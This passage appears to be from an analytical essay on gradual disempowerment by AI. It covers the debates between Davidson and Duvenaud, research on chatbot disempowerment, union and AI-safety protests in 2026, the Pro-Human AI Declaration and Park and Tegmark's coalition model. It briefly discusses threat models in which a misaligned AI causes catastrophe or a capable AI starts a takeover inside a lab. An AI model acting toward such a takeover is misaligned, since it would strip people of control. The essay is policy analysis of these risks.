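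The philosopher Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each loss of influence worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to fight back much earlier, with serious conflict before AI is powerful enough to cause the catastrophe, because they react to what they think is coming.

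Recent strikes and ballot measures support his claim that people will resist, but they do not show that resistance will succeed. The claims company's staff would have done much better to strike before the AI arrived.

### Would owners run out of customers?

Another common reply is that companies need customers who have money to spend. This is true of companies as a group, but each one would prefer its rivals to pay the wages. A car maker that replaces its workers saves all their wages and loses, at most, the few sales it would have made to them.

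Drago and Laine accept that cafés and other businesses that serve ordinary people would suffer. They expect the rest of the economy to carry on, with AI companies, landlords, energy firms and governments buying from one another. Very rich owners might also want enormous projects, such as a colony on Mars, which could keep factories busy without ordinary customers. Still, owners who sell to the public would lose money and could lobby for a basic income, so workers might have some wealthy allies.

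### Losing power to people or to machines

Davidson's main objection is that the argument doesn't show that everyone would lose power. If machines do all the work, the income goes to the machines' owners, who are people. He accepts that most people could lose their influence this way, but doubts that the few dozen who run the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs, as long as their AI systems were aligned. They could ask a truthful AI adviser where events were heading, and they would be few enough to agree to stop. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

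Duvenaud answers that people can keep formal ownership but lose the wealth and power that used to come with it. English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Owners who neither understood the machine economy nor contributed to it would have to hope that the state kept enforcing their property rights.

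The royal example is weaker than it looks, because English kings lost power partly to people who wanted it, not merely because others did the work. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and his son James II fled from an invading army. Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep some small share forever. On the evidence so far, Davidson's argument is stronger, and rule by a few owners is the more likely danger.

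The distinction hardly matters to a dismissed bookkeeper, who has lost her influence either way, but it matters more for deciding whether this is an existential risk. Even so, a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might also meet Bostrom's definition. In the best outcome Drago and Laine describe, society becomes a "more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where everyone lives well but nobody without capital can change anything. In the worst, the pursuit of money and power through AI slowly drives humanity extinct.

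### What researchers have measured

Nobody has yet shown that gradual disempowerment is under way. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that high use of AI is poor evidence of it, because a programmer who has AI write all her code may have gained power over her work.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with chatbots for signs that people were forming false beliefs, adopting values that were not their own or acting against their own values. Anthropic's summary reports that potentially disempowering conversations are becoming more common. Users tend to like these conversations at the time, but rate them poorly when they seem to have acted on the result. This worrying pattern suggests that people may not notice when they give up too much. But the study measures effects on individuals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whether institutions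 still need people. If they don't, even a worker who uses chatbots wisely could lose her power to strike.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), an Oxford economics paper, also describes AI concentrating the economy and breaking democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome. His paper is dated within a day of the first version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper. *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, concludes that large-scale automation of labour and rising inequality threaten democracies most.

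Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND, suggest something more practical to measure. They advise governments and companies to track how many people remain in "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. They also advise checking whether an organisation could return to human decisions if necessary, which requires keeping people who know how to make them. A union could ask for both checks in a contract. At the claims company, it might ask how many payments need a person's approval and how many claims the staff could process without the AI.

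### A slow danger and a sudden one

Gradual disempowerment requires much wider adoption of AI than a sudden takeover, which a very capable AI could begin inside one laboratory. Institutions stop needing people only once they have replaced them with AI. In its full form, gradual disempowerment requires AI and robots that can do nearly all work, including manual and military work, more cheaply than people can, but the AI need not be far cleverer than any human.

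The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would therefore protect much better against gradual disempowerment than against a takeover, because people would have years to respond. Davidson thinks this is a reason to leave much of the problem until it is easier to see. Waiting would make sense if people kept their bargaining power in the meantime, but the claims company's staff lost theirs while everything still looked normal.

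Drago and Laine expected a fairly slow transition, partly because robots would take time to develop. They also relied on an early trend which implied that AI was almost seven years away from reliably completing month-long software tasks, but progress has since sped up.

The two dangers can also occur together. Duvenaud estimates a 70 to 80 per cent chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100. He thinks the most likely course is that people gradually lose some of their power and then lose control of a misaligned AI or suffer a faster takeover. Workers with little power left would struggle to demand that a company stop.

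### Keeping people needed

Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make people more productive, so that institutions have a reason to invest in people for as long as possible. They also want stronger democratic institutions, and technical defences against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI. This is close to what Acemoglu and his co-authors asked for in 2021.

Some unions want staffing rules, but a worker is harder to dispense with when the company needs their skill than when the law requires the job. Minneapolis councillors, for example, wanted a monitor in every robotaxi. That job would have existed because of the law, and a later council could have repealed it. A legal requirement can still be valuable, though, if it gives workers enough power to defend it.

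Drago and Laine also oppose a global pause on AI of the kind the campaign group PauseAI proposes. They argue that an authority strong enough to enforce a pause would have to concentrate power in very few hands, the outcome they most want to avoid. Sanders's proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence, with its charters and prison terms, would raise the same worry. But an AI company that nobody can stop also concentrates power, and voters can at least replace the government that runs a department.

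## Joint protests and declarations: attempts at an alliance

If replacing workers could take away people's control of their future, unions and the AI safety movement have a reason to work together. They have tried to since 2024, through letters, marches and a declaration. They have found it fairly easy to agree on statements to sign, but neither side has done much for the other.

### Actors and SB 1047

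In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophes. It would not have helped actors with pay or digital replicas. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the debate while legislators considered the bill, but on 9 September it urged Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter to sign it.

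The National Organization for Women (NOW) also wrote to Newsom. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) suggests that both organisations saw strategic value in joining the coalition behind the bill. NOW saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold Big Tech to account. Supporters could also present it as a modest request, since it covered only very powerful and expensive systems. Film and television stars, many of them SAG-AFTRA members, sent Newsom their own letter, saying that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but about protecting everyone.

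That month Newsom went to SAG-AFTRA's headquarters to sign two bills on digital replicas, then vetoed SB 1047. The union had pushed for the replica bills from the start but had only endorsed SB 1047. An ally with its own demands is easy for a politician to satisfy separately. The endorsement was also easy to give, since no actor's job depended on SB 1047 failing. Electricians would find it harder to support a pause on data centres, because building them provides electricians with work.

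### London, 28 February 2026

About 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind on 28 February 2026. PauseAI, which campaigns for a worldwide pause in developing the most advanced AI, organised the march with several other groups. The main one was Pull the Plug, a left-leaning campaign against the harms of existing AI. A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion had set it up a few months earlier.

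The groups marched together but had no demand in common. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) called on the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause as a first step towards binding international rules. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with the legal power to decide how companies develop AI.

The speeches were just as mixed, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, the host asked whether people trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, data and children, and the crowd shouted "no" each time. Three authors and illustrators of picture books came because they feared that AI would copy their work and replace them. One had made a flag that read "AI is the thief of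 everything". Another marcher, who had a master's degree in computational intelligence, was mainly worried about extinction and said he was "not a luddite".

Afterwards, people discussed in small groups what should happen next. At one table, the thing everyone could agree on was that people should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp.

Some protesters disliked the views of the people they marched with. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears that AI could cause human extinction, thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and complained of "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing", Understanding AI reported. Another marcher, sayyesdono, complained instead in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* about a lot of hype and "Doomer anti AGI rhetoric" from speakers who praised AI as transformative, and called that "the worst possible popular front".

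Miller (2026), PauseAI's British director, was much happier with the march. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls it a great success in bringing together two historically opposed groups, with PauseAI and Pull the Plug "represented in equal numbers". A commenter pointed out that equal numbers would mean only about 150 people had come to ask for a pause.

Explaining PauseAI UK's view of job losses, Miller says they are very important in their own right, but also "a good stepping stone" towards confronting the risk of extinction, because people find them easier to picture. That is a sensible way to recruit, but a union official might still wonder what would happen to the jobs once people had turned their attention to extinction.

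### San Francisco, March to September

Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco three weeks later, had a much clearer purpose. The organisers asked only that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI publicly promise to stop developing more advanced models if every other major laboratory did the same.

The lead organiser, Michaël Trazzi, had made this demand before. In September 2025 he and another man spent two and a half weeks on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office. Four months later a journalist asked the company's head, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company joined, and he said, "I think so." Trazzi wanted a request that the companies' own staff could support, and he told Understanding AI that he had not tried to hold the largest possible anti-AI protest. He aimed above all at Anthropic's employees because, as he explained in *Michaël Trazzi's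 Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026), Anthropic had just removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy.

Understanding AI put the crowd at 200, compared with about 25 at earlier American protests about AI safety, and Stop The AI Race's event page listed 189 people as attending. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported only "dozens". The speakers included Nate Soares, University of Montreal professor David Krueger and Berkeley professor Will Fithian. Fithian had come from his son's sixth birthday party and wept at the thought that the boy might not survive. A few speakers talked about chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves, but most people at the march were worried about AI taking over.

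Some coverage of the protest used an AI-generated picture of a dense crowd and a woman shouting in front of a banner that read "SAVE OUR JOBS". The real crowd was mostly men and nearly all white, according to Transformer, and one real sign was a joke about whether Sam Altman is "consistently candid".

The next march, on 11 July, was larger and more varied. Trazzi listed 13 groups in the coalition and quoted the writer Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants would come from groups like those fighting data centres. The demand stayed almost the same. *You should come to the AI protest*, an appeal to people in the AI safety movement, warned them to expect marchers who cared about water use or child safety. But it described the protest's purpose as a conditional pause, and listed the value of human labour falling to zero among the reasons for one. Hunter (2026) reported in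 *Photos* that hundreds came. One marcher, the writer Robin Sloan (2026), says in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would not have joined a march organised around the idea of "AI BAD", but that he admired the precision of the demand.

A single narrow demand therefore seems to hold a mixed crowd together better than a list of grievances does. But this demand was the AI safety movement's, and even if every company had agreed to it, the models already on sale would still have been replacing illustrators and call-centre staff. The protests also did not keep growing. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at a rally on 17 September.

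### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute made the most ambitious attempt at an alliance in January 2026, when it brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) reports that none of them knew who else was coming until they arrived. The group included union representatives, church leaders and conservative academics.

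According to Hardin's *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (2026), they were there to ratify a text that participants had drafted in several earlier workshops. The Future of Life Institute published the text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on 4 March. It has 33 principles under five themes.

| Theme | Number of principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | An off-switch for powerful AI; no race to superintelligence |
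| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Tests of chatbots for harm to mental health; labels on AI-made content |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; rights over personal data |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Liability for defects; criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm |

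Replacement is prominent in the preamble, which describes a "race to replace" people as creators and carers, "then in most jobs and decision-making roles". The principles offer workers much less. One is that society should share the benefits of AI "broadly", and another is that decisions about AI's role in transforming work need "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree". None of the 33 principles mentions unions, wages or layoffs. Nobody could use them to decide whether an insurer may replace its claims handlers, whereas an arbitrator can decide whether a studio has broken SAG-AFTRA's contract.

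The clause on superintelligence is far more definite. It calls for a prohibition on development until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". The second condition could matter to workers, because voters who expected to lose their jobs to superintelligence could withhold their support even if scientists agreed it was safe.

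The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its website lists these three union bodies alongside PauseAI and ControlAI, two groups that campaign against superintelligence. Individual supporters include the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader.

### What a signature commits anyone to

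Signing the declaration commits an organisation to almost nothing. Signatories "agree with the spirit" of its principles but do not promise to spend money, support a bill or refuse a contract. The AFL-CIO's technology institute signed, but the AFL-CIO itself did not. The teachers' union endorsed a ban on developing superintelligence while OpenAI and Anthropic were helping to fund its training academy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that the new allies "don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears".

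The alliance did not extend to elections either. In a North Carolina primary in March, a political fund led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat Nida Allam, the candidate Bernie Sanders had endorsed. In San Francisco, one of Wiener's opponents for a seat in Congress was a former chief of staff to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had introduced the data-centre moratorium with Sanders.

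Still, the signatures have some use. A senator who wants to restrict superintelligence can now point to support from actors and teachers, which would be harder to dismiss than a list of computer scientists. The campaign group Ekō is collecting signatures from the public for the same reason, and promises in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) to deliver them to policymakers and company executives.

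By September 2026 there was also a permanent body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, with more than 50 member organisations. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, co-founded it. Its five programmes cover policy, building safer AI systems, cooperation among countries other than the United States and China, campaign messages, and markets. The markets programme includes plans to spread the economic benefits of AI, but none of the five is specifically about workers.

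Labour groups led the workers' letter to Congress this time, and an existential-risk group joined them. In spring 2026, 40 organisations asked Congress to put workers at the centre of any federal AI law. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute and three other organisations led the effort, and the signatories included the AFL-CIO, large unions of public employees, service staff and shop workers, and the Writers Guild of America West. The letter covers discrimination, surveillance and economic security, and does not mention extinction or superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the others had submitted the letter, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

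The institute had a good reason to sign. The letter asks Congress to make federal law "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states can go further, and criticises President Trump's attempt to block state laws on AI. Unions want states to protect workers, and people who fear extinction want another state to pass something like SB 1047, so both groups need states to keep the power to regulate AI. The letter is a firmer basis for cooperation than the declaration because both groups would benefit from the same vote in Congress.

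### A model of a divided movement

Max Tegmark helped coordinate the declaration, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), and had already used a mathematical model to argue for such an alliance. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) imagine a "pro-human movement" that wants AI to assist people without replacing them, opposed by an "AI replacement movement" that wants no such limits. They ask when the groups within the pro-human movement should unite, and why they often don't.

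The first half of the model describes a series of battles, such as lawsuits, strikes and votes. The pro-human movement has *m* parts and its opponents have *n*. Each side divides its total strength equally among its parts, and the opponents are *s* times as strong overall. The chance of winning a battle depends on the strength of the two parts that meet, so a movement in many pieces sends a weak piece to each fight. The pro-human movement wins the whole conflict once it is *n* victories ahead, and loses once it is *m* behind. Writing *x* for *s* × *m* / *n*, its chance of winning overall is

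(1 − *x*^*m*) / (1 − *x*^(*m*+*n*)),

or *m* / (*m* + *n*) when *x* is exactly 1.

Division has one advantage, which is that a movement with more parts can survive more defeats. Suppose the opponents have two parts. The formula then gives these chances of victory for the pro-human movement:

| Parts in the pro-human movement | Opponents half as strong | Opponents twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 33% |
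| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 67% | 6% |

A movement split in two does slightly better than a united one against weak opponents, but any split lowers the chance of success against strong ones. Park and Tegmark's main result generalises the last column. If the opponents are strong enough, a fully united movement has the best chance, and the chance falls towards zero as the movement splits further.

The second half of the model explains why people might refuse to unite anyway. Each member votes on whether to merge some of the parts, and any member can veto. If the merger goes ahead, each member bears a cost *c* immediately. If the movement then wins, each receives a benefit *b* in every later period. Those benefits are worth *b* / (*e*^*r* − 1) today, where *r* is the member's discount rate. A member agrees if the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of winning, is at least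 *c*.

Suppose a bookkeeper belongs to a two-part movement whose opponents are twice as strong as it is. Merging the two parts would raise the chance of winning from 20 to 33 per cent. If winning is worth $30,000 to her, she should accept a merger that costs her up to $4,000. If she thinks her job is safe and winning is worth only $3,000 to her, she will veto a merger that costs her more than $400.

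Members may also refuse because they care little about the future, or because they expect to gain if the other side wins. Others think the result is already certain, so making sacrifices for unity would not change it. Park and Tegmark conclude that people whose jobs AI is already taking need to convince the people who are next. One of their examples is illustrators, some of whom accepted in 2022 that AI art was overhyped and decided to wait. Within a year, image generators had improved enormously. Their evidence for this example is a few social media posts, one of which advertised an episode of Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's podcast.

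The model explains one real case rather well. The AFL-CIO behaves almost as if its member unions had a veto, and the construction unions have used that power to keep it from supporting a pause on data centres. But Park and Tegmark call a member who expects to gain from the other side's victory "collaborationist". An electrician who would lose 60 hours of work a week under a pause has an ordinary conflict of interest, and calling it collaboration is unlikely to win her over.

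The conclusion also depends on strong assumptions. The most important is that a single victory would help everyone at once. Real proposals seldom work like that. Even a complete ban on superintelligence, for example, would do little for illustrators. Another assumption is that uniting would not weaken the movement. In London, each half of the crowd put off some people in the other half. If a merged movement lost a third of its supporters, it might have been better off divided.

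The model also leaves out separate deals, in which opponents offer one part of the movement what it wants in return for abandoning the rest. This is an old way to divide a coalition. Newsom did something similar in 2024, whether or not he meant to, when he signed the actors' bills and vetoed the safety bill.

### Leicht and McCoy on a mass movement

Some people in AI safety think an alliance would be a mistake even if it held together. Matthew Barnett argued against siding with artists because he thought copyright law was poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues more broadly that a popular movement would be impossible to steer.

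His first worry is that the right demands keep changing. Useful policies go out of date as researchers learn more and AI develops in unexpected ways. Experts can switch to new policies, but a movement cannot, because its members joined for a particular demand and feel betrayed when leaders drop it. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction going down. He gives a limit on models trained with 10^25 operations as one example of a demand that would already be unworkable. A year later, Sanders used that threshold for the immediate pause in his superintelligence bill.

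Leicht also expects more popular causes to take over the movement. To attract large numbers, it would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and big companies, and those could easily become its main focus. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Cathy Rogers, who studies protest movements, on how climate campaigners avoided this. The campaigners disagree about a great deal but share the goal of slowing global warming. The nearest equivalent for AI is "slow down", which PauseAI's head, Maxime Fournes, told the London crowd was everyone's conclusion. But Fournes wants companies to slow the development of new models, while an illustrator mostly wants her clients to stop using the models that already exist.

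Finally, Leicht fears for the movement's credibility. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. He thinks they did so partly because they believed the public's anger was real. If they learned that AI safety donors had organised such anger, they might ignore it next time. Moderate experts would also get the blame for whatever the most extreme protesters did.

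On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks Leicht's position amounts to "anti-politics". Congress will pass laws on AI regardless, he told Transformer, and the organised groups that turn up will shape them. If the movement of people who fear extinction stays away, he said, "its concerns will be left out". The movement cannot match the industry's money, so it needs allies with members and votes. McCoy thinks job losses, surveillance and extinction risk all stem from a few unaccountable billionaires having too much power.

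McCoy is right about how laws get made. The electricians' union has had far more influence over data-centre policy than any philosopher, because it can ask its members to lobby Congress. In a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll, every demographic group also ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, so people campaigning on it are unlikely to win alone. But the same poll supports Leicht's argument, because if legislators give organised groups what they ask for, a coalition in which most people rank extinction last will probably get laws about its other concerns.

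The two men disagree less than it first appears. Leicht wants narrow groups that speak credibly for their own members, such as workers on labour and artists on copyright. He would presumably not object to SAG-AFTRA bargaining over replicas and sometimes endorsing a safety bill. The evidence so far favours such loose cooperation. While the London marchers had to listen to one another's speeches, the unions and the Future of Life Institute could sign the letter on state laws without first agreeing about superintelligence.

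### Which side of AI safety?

A union looking for allies in AI safety would also find the movement divided. Tegmark (2025) distinguishes two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* People in the first, which he labels "Race to superintelligence safely", think superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. People in the second think nobody should race to build it. In 2023 people from both camps, including Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, signed a statement that AI could cause extinction. In 2025 Tegmark offered the heads of the leading American AI companies a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and none signed.

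Some readers objected that the title encouraged people to take sides. One said he belonged to neither camp, because he wanted countries to coordinate but did not think a relatively responsible company should stop on its own. An OpenAI employee opposed the prohibition itself, arguing that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that a ban would push companies and governments to develop AI in secret.

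Workers have little to gain from the first camp, which includes the heads of companies that sell AI to replace them. If this camp succeeds, the AI that replaces workers will be safer and better. The Pro-Human Declaration belongs to the second camp because it calls for much the same prohibition as the 2025 statement.

Some members of the second camp never want anyone to build superintelligence, while others would allow it once researchers could show that it was safe. Commenters on Tegmark's post thought this made no practical difference for now, because both groups want the same ban. It would matter a great deal to workers later, because even a safe superintelligence could do nearly every job. If researchers solved alignment, many of the unions' allies would want to lift the ban just when the unions needed it most.
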